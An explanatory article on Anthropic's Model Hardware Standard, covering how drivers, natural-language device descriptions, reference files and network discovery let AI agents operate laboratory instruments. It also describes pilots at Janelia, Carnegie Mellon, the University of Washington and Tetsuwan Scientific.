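# How the Model Hardware Standard describes lab instruments to AI agents

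## What is the Model Hardware Standard, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a specification that lets AI systems operate physical devices such as microscopes, pipetting robots and robotic arms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, opened it as a research preview on 27 August 2026. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia that is part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). A device connects to MHS through software that accepts commands in a common form and contains a description of the machine, including facts usually kept in a manual or an operator's memory. Anthropic says this description lets an AI system use an instrument it has never seen before.

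Anthropic has not yet published the specification for the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), the written rules that anyone could follow to make products that work together. Outsiders know about MHS from the company's announcement, laboratories that tried early versions, and manufacturers now adding support, so anything more detailed than their accounts is inference.

### Agents, harnesses and drivers

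A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own, it can explain how to run a centrifuge but cannot start one. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools and reading the results. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model a list of tools, checks its output for a request to use one, carries out the request and returns the result as new text. The model then produces its next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

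The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol that lets models call outside tools and data sources, so toolmakers don't have to write a separate connector for every AI product. In *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026), Alek Kemeny, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, compares MCP to USB. The article also describes MHS as built on MCP. Anthropic says more loosely that any harness can reach MHS devices through standard protocols, including MCP. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) adds that agents can use a command line or code instead. MHS therefore doesn't appear to depend on MCP.

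A driver is software that translates between a computer and one device, such as a printer. A programmable interface, or API, lets software, as well as a person, command a device. An instrument can have a driver but no API, as when the maker's program on the attached computer communicates with the instrument but responds only to mouse clicks.

### One bench, three ways in

Much of the routine work in a biology laboratory is done in plates, which are plastic trays with rows of small wells that each hold a separate sample. A liquid handler is a robot that pipettes measured volumes between wells and tubes. A plate reader measures light from each well. A robotic arm carries the plate between the two machines. The BCA assay, a standard test for the total amount of protein in a sample, uses all three. The liquid handler mixes the samples with a reagent that changes colour where protein is present,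 the arm moves the plate to the reader, and the reader measures the colour.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had such a bench for dose-response experiments, which measure a substance's effect at a series of dilutions. *Model Hardware Standard*, a commentary on the early pilots by the IT company noze, describes how software could reach each machine. The liquid handler accepted commands only through ActiveX/COM, an old Microsoft mechanism that lets one Windows program operate another. A scheduler controlled the arm, and moving the arm meant putting a job file in a folder that the scheduler monitored. The plate reader had no programmable interface, only an on-screen program. These machines and some monitoring cameras were spread across three computers.

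With these interfaces, someone must write code to move a plate from the liquid handler to the reader. The code must detect over ActiveX/COM that pipetting is complete, produce a job file in the scheduler's format, confirm that the arm has put the plate down and released it, and start a measurement in a program designed for a person using a mouse. A laboratory with a different arm could reuse very little of this code.

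"Every device you add complicates the picture," Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, told Buntz. Bast estimated that integration takes weeks for a complicated experiment. If a specialist writes a separate integration for each pair of devices, *n* devices need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 integrations. With a common interface, each device needs one driver, for a total of *n*. For three instruments, both totals are three, so a common interface wouldn't reduce the number for a bench like Carnegie Mellon's. For seven, the totals are 21 and seven. The pairwise figure is a maximum, since few experiments need every device to exchange data with every other. Other laboratories with the same instrument can also reuse its driver.

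Virginie Ruetten, a neuroscientist at Janelia, had a microscopy rig that depended on seven programs from different vendors with no shared interface. According to noze's account of the pilot, adding a camera to the rig used to take days and takes minutes with MHS.

People not involved in MHS had described the same problem before Anthropic announced the standard. *UniLabOS* (2025), a paper on an operating system for automated laboratories, lists the connections that a modern laboratory mixes: USB, Ethernet, manufacturers' proprietary protocols, and RS-232 and GPIB, which date from the 1960s. Each new device therefore needs custom drivers and fragile connecting code, which the paper calls an "integration tax". Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) describes setting up an experiment on laboratory robots as "surprisingly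 slow", which is why researchers at the US government laboratory built an AI agent to translate experimental goals into instructions for a particular robot. Machines can also differ in the programming languages they support. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) gives the example of one machine that supports only Python and another that uses Java.

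Nearly everyone who describes the problem is also offering a remedy, so claims about its size call for some caution. MBF Bioscience, whose ScanImage software runs laser-scanning microscopes, describes the problem more specifically than most. ScanImage already controls scanners, stages and focusing devices from many makers, but the microscope must still be connected to the rest of the experiment, such as the equipment that shows an animal a stimulus and delivers its reward. Scientists often do this with their own scripts, written for a single experiment or laboratory.

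Anthropic says that setting up and integrating hardware usually takes weeks or months, and that MHS cuts this to "hours or minutes". The Carnegie Mellon team spent about eight hours writing its drivers and the layer that coordinates them, while a vendor usually takes several weeks for such a setup. At the University of Washington, Zihao Song, a PhD student, connected six instruments in under a week. Both results roughly fit the claim, though Song's is closer to days than to hours. Neither is a controlled comparison, because nobody timed the same people integrating the same equipment without MHS. Some of the time saved may also come from having a capable AI model write the code, which a laboratory could do without a standard. Anthropic notes that many developers already use Claude Code, its programming agent, to work with individual pieces of equipment.

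### Facts that no command returns

Even if one program can control every instrument on the bench, an agent using it could still ruin a specimen. For example, it could raise the power of a microscope's laser, and too much light damages some samples, according to SiliconANGLE. Someone who has used that microscope for a year knows roughly how high the power can go, but the command doesn't include that information.

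The second gap Anthropic wants MHS to close is missing knowledge about the hardware, which better cabling or cleaner code would not supply. The company's example is the weight of a robotic arm, which matters for moving the arm safely but which an agent may not be able to work out from the code. So far, such facts have been kept in paper manuals, on one user's computer, or as tacit knowledge that people never write down. Ruetten's rig is another example, because its seven programs had to start in a fixed order. Even if each program had come with a faultless API, probably none of the APIs would have included that order, because it concerned how the programs worked in combination.

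People often close this gap without noticing, as when a new student asks the colleague at the next bench. When that colleague leaves, the equipment may stand idle. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* quotes Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic: "In many cases, the science doesn't happen because you can't use the equipment." An agent is worse placed than the student because it has only its general training, whatever text the harness supplies and whatever it can learn by trial and error. Trial and error is risky on a machine that can crash a lens into a sample.

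MHS addresses both problems through the driver. For the connection problem, every MHS driver offers the same basic commands, called primitives. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also makes the device visible on the network in a standard format, so that agents and other devices can find it. For the knowledge problem, a user describes the device in ordinary language within the driver, which uses the description to generate a reference file for the agent. In its announcement, Anthropic writes that this file "gives the agent everything it needs to know to operate the device", but also acknowledges that Claude's grasp of space and physical behaviour is limited enough to need expert oversight, so the claim is best read as a design goal.

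The company's one hardware requirement is that a device have a programmable interface. It is working with manufacturers on machines that lack one, and Kemeny told Forlini that scientists should eventually be able to buy instruments that work with MHS out of the box. It is unclear how strict the requirement is, because the Carnegie Mellon team connected a plate reader that, by noze's description, did not meet it. Their driver presumably operated the on-screen program in place of a person, though such workarounds tend to break when the maker rearranges the screen.

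### From the HHMI partnership to the preview

On 2 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two research organisations, the Allen Institute and HHMI. The Allen Institute partnership concerned data analysis by teams of agents. The HHMI partnership, based at Janelia, was to develop specialised AI agents for laboratories, connected to scientific instruments and the software that analyses their data. HHMI had been running a wider programme, AI@HHMI, since 2024, and plans to spend $500 million on AI in science over a decade, according to HHMI Janelia.

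Janelia was a natural place for this because it builds research tools as well as using them. Its scientists developed widely used calcium indicators, proteins that make the firing of neurons visible under a microscope, and advanced super-resolution microscopy. Cool told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, that this emphasis on tools was one reason for choosing Janelia, because speeding up work there also helps many other laboratories.

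The February announcement does not mention a hardware standard, and Anthropic has not explained how MHS relates to the partnership, but the two are probably directly connected because they share a campus and an aim. According to noze, the technical work began with Bast, a researcher who tackled the problem at the bench with the idea of keeping the state of all the devices in one shared place in a computer's memory. Kemeny said in August that Anthropic had also spent a year putting AI to work in laboratories and factories and "kept hitting the same wall", the lack of any common way to connect a model to physical equipment.

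### What Anthropic released, and to whom

Anthropic opened the research preview of MHS, an early version, to a first set of scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers, and others can apply through a waitlist. The published results come from a handful of laboratories and hardware makers that had been using MHS during its development. Access to software that supports MHS is also restricted. Amazon Web Services is adding MHS support to Strands Robots, its library for connecting agents to robots, but only preview participants get that version. MBF Bioscience says it is still testing its MHS driver, which is not yet available to customers.

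For safety reasons, Anthropic wants to build safety evaluations and work out good practice with the first users before it makes the standard open source. It has promised to publish findings from the preview as guidance when it does, but has given no date for the open release. Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, Amazon's account of its part in the project, likewise attributes the application process to the need to validate the safety design first.

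The company also describes MHS as model-agnostic, meaning that agents built on other companies' models can use it. Nothing in the published design contradicts this, but the only model named in the announcement's examples is Claude.

On 29 August, two days after the launch, noze looked for what an outside engineer would need and found no specification text, licence, official code repository, written security model or conformance suite (tests that show whether a driver follows the standard). Until these exist, a buyer cannot independently check a manufacturer's claim that its instrument supports MHS. Some projects on GitHub already referred to MHS, but they were other people's responses to the announcement, and the developers of one said they were building while they waited for the real specification.

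On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's page still offered only the waitlist, and no specification, licence, official repository or wider access had appeared by early December.

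## What does an MHS driver tell an agent about a device?

Anthropic explains the MHS driver in two paragraphs of its announcement, one about the commands the driver accepts and one about the description it carries. The announcement doesn't include a sample description, but companies building drivers have added some detail.

### Read and write

Anthropic's phrase "commands like" leaves room for primitives other than read and write, while Strands Agents says there are exactly two. If there are only two, everything a machine does has to be expressed as a value that can be set. This suits a heater better than a lid, because opening a lid is an action. A driver could represent the action as a change of state, so that the agent writes "open" to the lid and then reads the lid to check that it has opened. Industrial controllers have worked in roughly this way for decades. An agent then has no new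 commands to learn for each new machine, but it has to rely almost entirely on the names and descriptions of the values to know what it is writing to.

A driver may have to cover many functions, as with ScanImage, the microscope software from MBF Bioscience. The company is testing a driver that lets an agent set a scan's geometry, timing and triggers, and choose which channels to record. The values an agent reads can include whole images, which it can fetch as they arrive, with metadata that identifies the region, channel and time. The agent can also monitor progress and system health, which helps software distinguish a slow run from a failing one.

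Which settings an agent may change also depends on timing. Before a run, it can set the entire configuration, which the driver validates in full. Once scanning has begun, it can change only a deliberately short list of parameters. A good description of ScanImage therefore presumably has to include when each setting can change.

### Why the code is not enough

A capable agent can read a driver's source code and work out the commands, the order of their arguments and often the permitted values. But it may not find the weight of a robotic arm there, which Anthropic gives as an example of what the description has to supply.

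The announcement does not go into the physics, but a simple case shows why weight matters. Treat the arm as a single mass *m* moving in a straight line at speed *v*. Its kinetic energy is ½*mv*², and if its brakes apply a constant force *F*, it travels a further *mv*²/2*F* before it stops. Suppose that two arms accept the same command to move at half a metre per second, and that each has brakes that apply 15 newtons. An arm with 3 kilograms of moving parts stops in 2.5 centimetres. One with 30 kilograms needs 25 centimetres, and it hits anything in its path with ten times the energy. The code for both arms could be identical line for line. (A real heavy arm would have stronger brakes, but their strength need not appear in the code either.)

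The same speed setting can affect a sample differently on different centrifuges. noze describes a pilot by the laboratory-automation company Tetsuwan Scientific in which a protocol can call for spinning a sample at 15,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) without naming a centrifuge. The company's software finds a compatible machine and converts the value into that machine's parameters. But at a fixed speed, the force on the sample is proportional to the tube's distance from the axis. At 15,000 rpm, a sample experiences about 20,000 times the force of gravity in a centrifuge that holds the tube 8 centimetres from the axis, and about 25,000 times in one that holds it 10 centimetres away. Anyone who wants the same result from both centrifuges needs that distance, which is usually in the manual.

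Some of the most useful knowledge about a device is how it fails. QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, has to keep its lasers locked, meaning held at exact frequencies. After a disturbance, a laser can settle stably at the wrong frequency and still look locked, according to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026). An agent that checked only for stability would miss the error, so QuEra's recovery program also compares the wavelength with an absolute reference before reporting success. Physicists working with this type of laser had passed such know-how from student to student for more than twenty years.

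Anthropic does not sort device knowledge into kinds, but doing so makes it easier to see how far its published account reaches.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Place in Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | An instrument measures temperature and can change it | Covered: the reference file lists what a device can measure and what an agent can adjust |
| Units and ranges | Degrees Celsius, from 25 to 70 | Partly covered: the file lists safety limits, but Anthropic does not mention units |
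| Physical properties | The weight of a robotic arm | Covered: this is Anthropic's own example |
| Local setup | The order in which the seven programs on Ruetten's microscopy rig had to start | Partly covered: an agent can ask users about their setup, but the listed contents of the file do not include it |
| Known failures | A laser that looks locked at the wrong frequency | Not mentioned |

The design would allow a user to write down a known failure. Anthropic says it wants the driver to hold tacit knowledge, among other things, and a warning about false locks would take only a sentence or two. It is unclear whether anyone would think to write that warning, and whether it would then reach the file that the agent reads.

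### Tags and the people who fill them

Users write such facts in parts of the driver called tags. They can fill in the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about their hardware. Anthropic has not said how many tags a driver has, whether they have fixed headings or whether any are required.

Writing the tags by hand gives the user control over the wording, but it relies on the user to think of everything that matters. Experienced operators may struggle to do this because they no longer notice much of what they know. An interviewer can help by asking about it. For example, a model that has seen the manuals of many similar instruments might ask whether a lid has to be shut first, which the owner would never have thought to mention.

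The interview may miss some problems, because a model with Claude's limited physical reasoning is unlikely to ask about a problem it does not recognise. At Genentech, for instance, researchers had to explain to Claude that bubbles were causing its errors. A model might also fill a gap with a plausible figure from its training, perhaps the specification of a similar instrument by the same maker. The user would have to read the finished tags to catch this, and Anthropic has not said whether the process includes such a check.

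Manufacturers may write much of the description instead. The Next Web describes a vendor using an MHS file to limit the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. According to Forlini, Anthropic is working on new instruments that support MHS from the start and helping makers add it to existing products. A good description would need both what the maker knows, such as how much load a joint can take, and what only the laboratory knows, such as that there is a shelf 40 centimetres to the left of the arm. Anthropic has not explained how a driver combines the two, or which limit applies if the maker allows a higher temperature than the laboratory does.

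Who writes the file could also matter legally in Europe. A new EU machinery regulation takes full effect on 20 January 2027 and covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. The Next Web argues that a file that restricts an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes it may have produced a regulated safety component. In high-risk categories, a manufacturer's own declaration of conformity will no longer be enough for such a component. This is the news outlet's reading, and its article cites no regulator who endorses it. The reading also seems to depend on whether the file itself restricts the arm or only describes to the agent restrictions that exist elsewhere, which Anthropic has left open.

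### The reference file

Anthropic says the reference file that the driver generates covers what the device can measure, what can be adjusted and what safety limits will be enforced. It introduces this list with "such as", so the file may hold more. Anthropic's main example of what an agent needs to know is the weight of an arm, which fits none of the three categories.

No explanation is given for why the driver generates a file when the agent could read the tags directly. One plausible reason is that a single file could combine the tags with the part of the description already in the driver's code. The code determines which values an agent can read and write, and the tags explain what those values mean.

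According to noze, the description is new because it is written for a model to read. Older standards such as SiLA 2 describe laboratory instruments in a fixed format for other programs to process. Those programs need every fact in an expected place, while a language model can use a sentence that nobody anticipated.

A reference file presumably covers facts that stay the same from day to day, and the agent reads current values from the device. At Janelia, programs read those values from the shared memory that Bast proposed. The two kinds of information are easy to confuse. For example, "The waste bin is in the left-hand slot" seems like a lasting fact about a liquid handler, but it becomes false if somebody moves the bin.

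### A heated shaker, from interview to first command

The example below follows Anthropic's published steps, but its device, questions and file layout are invented, and none of it is MHS syntax.

A heated shaker warms a plate of samples while shaking it to keep the contents mixed. Suppose a laboratory owns one with a programmable interface. Software can read the temperature and the shaking speed and set a target for each. The code accepts any target temperature from 0 to 99 but does not specify the unit.

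A technician installs the driver and lets an agent interview her about the device. She tells it that temperatures are in degrees Celsius. When the agent asks whether the whole range is usable, she explains that the machine has no cooling, so it cannot go below room temperature, and that she never sets it above 70 because the laboratory's plastic plates start to warp. She says the display shows the temperature of the metal block under the plate, where the sensor sits, rather than that of the samples. When the block is near body temperature, the liquid in the wells settles about 2 degrees below it after roughly ten minutes. She adds that somebody has to clamp the plate down before shaking, that the machine cannot detect the clamp, and that full wells spill above 1,200 rpm.

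The agent writes these answers into the tags, and the driver generates a reference file with contents like these:

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| What the device measures | Temperature of the metal block, in °C; shaking speed, in rpm |
| What an agent can adjust | Target block temperature; target shaking speed, where 0 stops the shaker |
| Limits that the driver enforces | Target temperature no higher than 70 °C; target speed no higher than 1,200 rpm |
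| Other facts from the tags | The device cannot cool below room temperature. Near 37 °C, liquid in the wells settles about 2 °C below the block after ten minutes. Somebody must clamp the plate before shaking, and no sensor detects the clamp. |

The last row goes beyond the three contents that Anthropic lists. Without it, most of what the technician explained would be lost.

A researcher now asks a different agent, which has never used this shaker, to keep a plate at 37 °C for half an hour with gentle shaking. The agent loads the reference file. Because no reading would show that the clamp is open, it asks the researcher to confirm that the plate is secure. Its first command reads the block temperature, which is 23 °C. It then sets the speed to 300 rpm and the target to 39 °C, to allow for the 2-degree difference. When the block reaches 39 °C, the agent waits ten minutes for the liquid to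 reach 37 °C before timing the half hour.

An agent that had only the code would probably have written 37. The shaker would have accepted the command, and every later reading would have shown 37, but the samples would have been at 35 for the whole half hour.

The researcher in this example gave the agent a goal and relied on the description to cover the machine's quirks. The Next Web reports a demonstration that seems to have worked similarly. According to Anthropic, a Genentech scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment, and Claude ran it autonomously on equipment that had an MHS description. The article doesn't include the PDF or the description, so readers can't tell how much each contributed.

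### Wrong, missing and outdated tags

A description can mislead if it gives the wrong unit. Suppose the technician had taken her upper limit for the same shaker from a manual that used Fahrenheit. The limit was 158 °F, or 70 °C, but she wrote only 158. If the file then listed the limit as 158 °C, it would offer no protection, because the shaker cannot get that hot.

A missing tag is harder to notice. If the technician had forgotten to mention the clamp, the file would look just as complete, and the agent would have no reason to ask about it. The agent might then start shaking a loose plate, and the speed reading would still match its target.

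Tags can also go out of date. If the laboratory installs a better metal block and the difference between block and liquid shrinks to half a degree, an agent that still allows for 2 degrees will hold the samples at 38.5 °C. QuEra lists a similar problem, stale calibrations (settings that no longer match the equipment), among the many edge cases that an automatic laser-recovery program has to handle.

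Errors in code are often easy to notice because a badly formed command tends to return an error message, but a false sentence about a clamp or a temperature difference produces no such message. An agent could catch some mistakes by comparing the file with the device's readings. For example, it would soon discover that a shaker listed as able to cool never got colder. It could not discover the 2-degree difference this way, because the only thermometer is in the block.

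People work from outdated manuals too, and an outdated MHS description should be easier to fix. If five researchers have each written the 2-degree correction into their own scripts, someone has to find and change all five to update it. With a tag, one edit should correct the description for every agent that uses the device. But an agent that relies on the driver's readings would miss the rattle of a loose plate, which a person standing beside the shaker would hear.

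### How a sentence becomes a limit

Free text can hold almost any fact about a machine, but it is difficult for software to check. A simple program can confirm that a maximum temperature of 70 °C is a number with a unit and falls within the shaker's range, but it can't check an instruction like "go easy on the heat with thin plates". Many limits are also conditional. The shaker might be safe at 95 °C with metal tubes but only at 70 °C with plastic plates. This is easy to write in a sentence, but a driver could enforce it only if it had a way to determine which was loaded.

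Anthropic's account doesn't explain how the natural-language tags become enforceable rules. The file generated from the tags lists limits that "will be enforced", which requires rules that a program can apply to numbers. Users might enter the limits separately as numbers and use the tags only to explain them. A language model might translate the tags into rules, in which case any mistranslation would be enforced too. Or the limits might already be in the driver's code, and the file would only list them.

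The partners' accounts suggest that limits are set in some structured form, rather than in sentences that a model interprets as it goes. Strands Agents writes that devices declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops. A bound is a limit on a value, and an interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. QuEra adds that enforcement happens at the hardware interface and does not depend on the model. MBF Bioscience validates a microscope's whole configuration before a run. That would be very hard to do from loose sentences, so the checks probably come from ScanImage's own code.

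If that reading is right, the driver enforces only part of an MHS description. It would refuse to heat the shaker to 95 °C regardless of what the agent understood, but the instruction to clamp the plate would work only if the agent read and followed it.

URML, an open language for writing robot tasks, puts much more of the description into structured form. Its maintainer compares it with MHS in a forum post, *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*. In URML, software checks a whole program against a list of the robot's capabilities and the site's safety limits before any command goes out. If the shaker had such a check, it could reject a plan to heat the samples to 50 °C and then chill them to 10 °C before the heating began, because the list would include no cooling. A driver that checks one command at a time might find the problem only when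 the samples were already hot. The maintainer regards MHS as a driver and description standard at the lowest layer, which would leave room for such a check above it. The check would still need capabilities and limits in a form that software can process, and it could use the warning about the clamp only if somebody turned that into a structured condition too.

### What Anthropic has not documented

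The schema is the most important part of the unpublished specification for understanding device descriptions. It formally defines which fields a description contains and what may go in each. It would show whether units are required, whether a limit is a number or a sentence, and whether there is a place for known failures or users have to fit them in elsewhere.

Anthropic has not explained versioning either. The standard will change, so an agent will need to know which version a driver follows. Each device's description will also change as laboratories replace parts and manufacturers update firmware. A date on every tag and a record of who last edited it would help an agent judge how far to trust an old figure. If somebody corrects a tag during an overnight run, it would also matter whether the agent receives the new file.

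Once conformance tests exist, they could check much of how the shaker's driver behaves. A test program could write a target of 71 °C and confirm that the driver refuses it, or check that every value in the file responds to a read. It could not determine whether plates warp above 70 °C or whether the liquid runs 2 degrees cool. A driver could pass every test and still contain a false description, so someone who knows the machine would have to check what the description says.

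The Carnegie Mellon team intends to publish the drivers it wrote for its own instruments, according to noze. These may become available before the specification does. If they include the tags, outsiders will be able to see how much researchers write down about machines they use every day.

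## How does an agent find, control and coordinate several instruments?

An agent must find a device before it can load the device's reference file. In many laboratories, a person types each instrument's network address or cable port into a settings file, which goes out of date whenever somebody moves an instrument to another computer.

### Finding devices on the network

MHS is meant to replace that file with discovery, in which each driver makes its device visible on the network. Anthropic hasn't published the standard format for this, but each device's entry would presumably need at least a name, a way to reach the driver and a link to the reference file.

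Strands Agents gives a fuller account of discovery in Strands Robots, Amazon's robotics library. Once a user turns on networking for a robot, it announces itself to the others and then sends heartbeats, short, regular messages showing that it is still connected. An agent that joins late can still see which robots are present and what they are doing, and nobody has to set up a central register. MHS may work in much the same way, but Amazon is describing its own network.

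After discovery, the agent still has to choose from a list of instruments. Two identical shakers would probably announce identical capabilities, so the agent would need a tag such as "left-hand bench" to tell which one holds the plate. The agent also can't tell from the network how a sample would get from one machine to another, since a listed centrifuge could be within the robotic arm's reach or two floors down.

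### Three routes to the hardware

Anthropic lists three ways for an agent to control the devices it has found: MCP, the command line and code files. It explains when to use code files but not how to choose between MCP and the command line, so the advice below on that choice is based on how the two generally work.

With MCP, the driver's commands appear among the model's tools, and the model processes each result before its next step. This suits work with an unfamiliar instrument, where each reading may change what the agent should do next. It also suits people using an ordinary chat application.

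Programming agents such as Claude Code already do much of their work on the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. An agent can send a command's output to a file and open only the part it needs, which helps when a camera returns hundreds of images that would otherwise fill the limited space the model has for input. A technician can also type the same command by hand. If the instrument still malfunctions, the agent's reasoning is probably not at fault.

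A code file is a saved program that sends a series of commands to one or more drivers. The agent writes it once, and the computer runs it without calling the model. Anthropic says the three routes together allow "orchestration across multiple devices via a single line of code". That line presumably starts a longer program that the agent or a person has already written.

### Why speed decides the route

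If an agent takes five seconds to read a result and choose its next command, a robotic arm moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 metres in that time, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records 150 images. The agent would be too slow to stop the arm from hitting an open lid, so the driver, or a faster program running beside it, has to check the lid.

Long, slow jobs pose a different problem. A program that checks an incubator every ten seconds for twelve hours takes 4,320 readings, nearly all of them uneventful. Passing each one through a language model would be expensive and would give the model more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic recommends code files both for long-running tasks and for operations that happen faster than the agent can reason.

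A deterministic script, which follows fixed logic with no model making decisions while it runs, is less flexible than an agent because it can handle only situations that its writer foresaw. If the arm drops a plate and the script has no instruction for dropped plates, the best outcome is that the script stops. In many experiments, a script can handle everything that happens within seconds, and the agent can examine the results between runs.

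### One plate, three machines

The table uses the BCA protein assay to show what such a script must contain, following one plate from the liquid handler to the arm to the reader. The commands are invented because Anthropic has not published any. The table omits the warming that the reaction usually needs, which takes about half an hour.

| Stage | Read first | Write | Wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
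| Pipetting | Liquid handler is idle; plate is in its slot | "Run" to the liquid handler | Pipetting finished; pipetting head parked clear of the plate |
| Pickup | Gripper is empty; reader's tray is empty | "Open" to the tray; the plate's slot as the arm's target; "close" to the gripper | Tray open; arm at the slot; gripper closed to the width of a plate |
| Delivery | Tray is still open | The tray as the arm's target; "open" to the gripper; the home position as the arm's target | Arm at the tray; gripper open; arm at home |
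| Measurement | Arm is at home | "Close" to the tray; 562 nanometres as the wavelength; "measure" to the reader | Tray closed; measurement finished, after which the script reads a value for each well |

Most of the risk lies in the last column. A liquid handler may report that it has finished when the last drop leaves the tip, while its head is still above the plate. An arm that moved on that signal alone would hit the head, so the script also waits for the parked position. The gripper width matters because an arm can close its fingers on nothing and still report success. Each wait also needs a time limit, because a jammed tray could otherwise hold up the script indefinitely.

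The agent could run this sequence itself over MCP. With ten write commands and five seconds of reasoning for each, it would add 50 seconds per plate. That hardly matters for one plate, but it comes to more than half an hour for forty. The delays would also vary from plate to plate, making the plates harder to compare, because the colour in a BCA assay keeps deepening slowly after the main reaction. A sensible agent would probably run the first plate step by step, learn how the machines behave, and then save the sequence as a code file.

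A script can also start the second plate on the liquid handler while the reader measures the first. The script then needs a way to reserve the arm, or two parts of the program could send it to different places at once.

### Janelia: a whole microscope in one dictionary

Every wait in that table requires one program to find out what another machine is doing. Virginie Ruetten's microscope rig at Janelia, which used seven separate vendor programs, was poorly equipped for this. The rig images zebrafish with a two-photon microscope, a laser-scanning microscope that can image deep into living tissue. Its light detectors ran in MATLAB, a programming environment for numerical work, and its cameras ran in other software.

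According to noze, the rig with MHS keeps its state in a single dictionary in shared memory. A dictionary is a list of names paired with values, such as a stage's height and its current setting in micrometres. Several programs can use shared memory at once. Operating systems normally keep each program's memory separate, so programs otherwise have to exchange messages to share anything.

Suppose the camera software has to label each image with the height of the stage. The stage's driver keeps the height up to date in the shared dictionary, and the camera software looks it up there instead of connecting to the stage's own program in whatever format that program accepts. The dictionary replaces these connections between devices, but each device still needs a driver because the dictionary cannot move a stage or trigger a camera.

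Ruetten's main finding was that the effort of integration stopped scaling with the number of devices. Each addition takes about the same effort, since an eighth device connects to the same dictionary as the second did. The total effort must still rise as a rig grows, because someone has to write or install each driver.

Arco Bast, who works in Janelia's Spruston lab, had the idea for the shared dictionary. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, traces the project to a collaboration between Bast and Anthropic's Alek Kemeny. Bast has used MHS to steer a microscope over a sample of neurons, adjusting the depth and taking pictures from the side while the microscope was running. With everything connected, he told Buntz, "running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it."

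Bast also said that devices communicate "at bare-metal speed", meaning with very little software in between. This is plausible for shared memory, from which a program can usually read a value in less than a millionth of a second, far faster than over a network. The instruments therefore don't have to wait for the slower agent. The camera and the stage can exchange data directly while the agent checks the same dictionary every few seconds and steps in when necessary.

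Shared state has well-known hazards. If the stage's driver crashes, its last reported height stays in the dictionary and looks current. Two programs might also write different targets to the same entry. Engineers usually store a time with each value so that old values can be spotted, and allow only one program to write to each entry. Anthropic has not yet published the specification, so it is unclear whether MHS requires either precaution.

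Ordinary shared memory also works only within one computer. Carnegie Mellon's bench was spread over three, so MHS must have some way to carry state between machines, and Strands Agents lists shared state among the things that run over an MHS network. Copies of the state on other machines would then lag slightly behind the original. A delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter when reading an incubator's temperature, but it could matter when a program is deciding whether an arm has left the path of a moving tray.

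### University of Washington: six instruments and a person on call

According to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, Zihao Song's earlier attempts to automate his bench took weeks, and he gave them up. With MHS, he connected six instruments in under a week, including the time spent writing the drivers.

Song, who works in the Baker and Pinglay labs, had a strong reason to keep trying because computers can propose far more proteins than people can test. He estimates that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing one at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. Industrial automation would help, but few university laboratories work at a scale where it pays for itself, so students end up changing plates at four in the morning.

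He built three things with the connected instruments, including a dashboard for monitoring them remotely, which needs only read commands, and an integration that lets a liquid handler and a robotic arm pass plates to each other without colliding. The arm is built on LeRobot, an open-source robotics library from the AI company Hugging Face, so the project did not depend on an expensive industrial robot. The usual way to prevent two machines from entering the same space during a handoff is the one in the plate example, where neither machine moves until the other reports that it is clear.

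The third is a qPCR run that an agent supervises. qPCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it, and measures a fluorescent signal that grows with the number of copies. In ideal conditions the DNA doubles in each cycle, so after *c* cycles a starting amount *N* becomes *N* × 2<sup>*c*</sup>. Plotting the signal against the cycle number gives the amplification curve, which stays flat at first, climbs steeply, then levels off as the reaction slows. A researcher who wants to use the copied DNA afterwards often prefers to stop before the curve levels off, because further cycles tend to add errors and unwanted products.

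In Anthropic's summary, the agent watches the curves and halts the procedure "at the right moment". *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* instead describes a system that recognises the pattern in the curve and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the system ends the reaction and sets the instrument to hold at 4 °C, which keeps the DNA stable until someone collects it.

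A language model is fast enough for this job, since a qPCR cycle usually takes a minute or two, which is ample time to examine each new point on the curve. The person may be slower. If Song took ten minutes to answer while the machine kept running two-minute cycles, the DNA would go through five more rounds of copying, which in ideal conditions would multiply it by 32. The agent would need to ask a few cycles early, or have permission to stop the run itself if nobody replied.

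Song's qPCR pilot is also an exception to the pattern noze sees in all the pilots, in which the agent writes a script and then has no further role. The agent remains involved throughout the qPCR experiment because the right time to stop depends on a curve that isn't known in advance. The pattern does fit QuEra's laser-recovery script well.

### Tetsuwan: protocols without named machines

Song knew which six instruments he had, but the laboratory-automation company Tetsuwan Scientific wants researchers to write experiments without knowing what equipment will run them. Tetsuwan describes its ResearchOS platform as a compiler that translates experiments written in ordinary language into code for laboratory robots.

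For the pilot, the company connected ResearchOS to MHS and ran a qPCR workflow for a citizen-science project on pollution in San Pedro Creek, California. ResearchOS holds the protocol, finds the machines present through MHS discovery, and adapts the protocol to them. Without discovery, someone would have to list every centrifuge for the compiler in advance.

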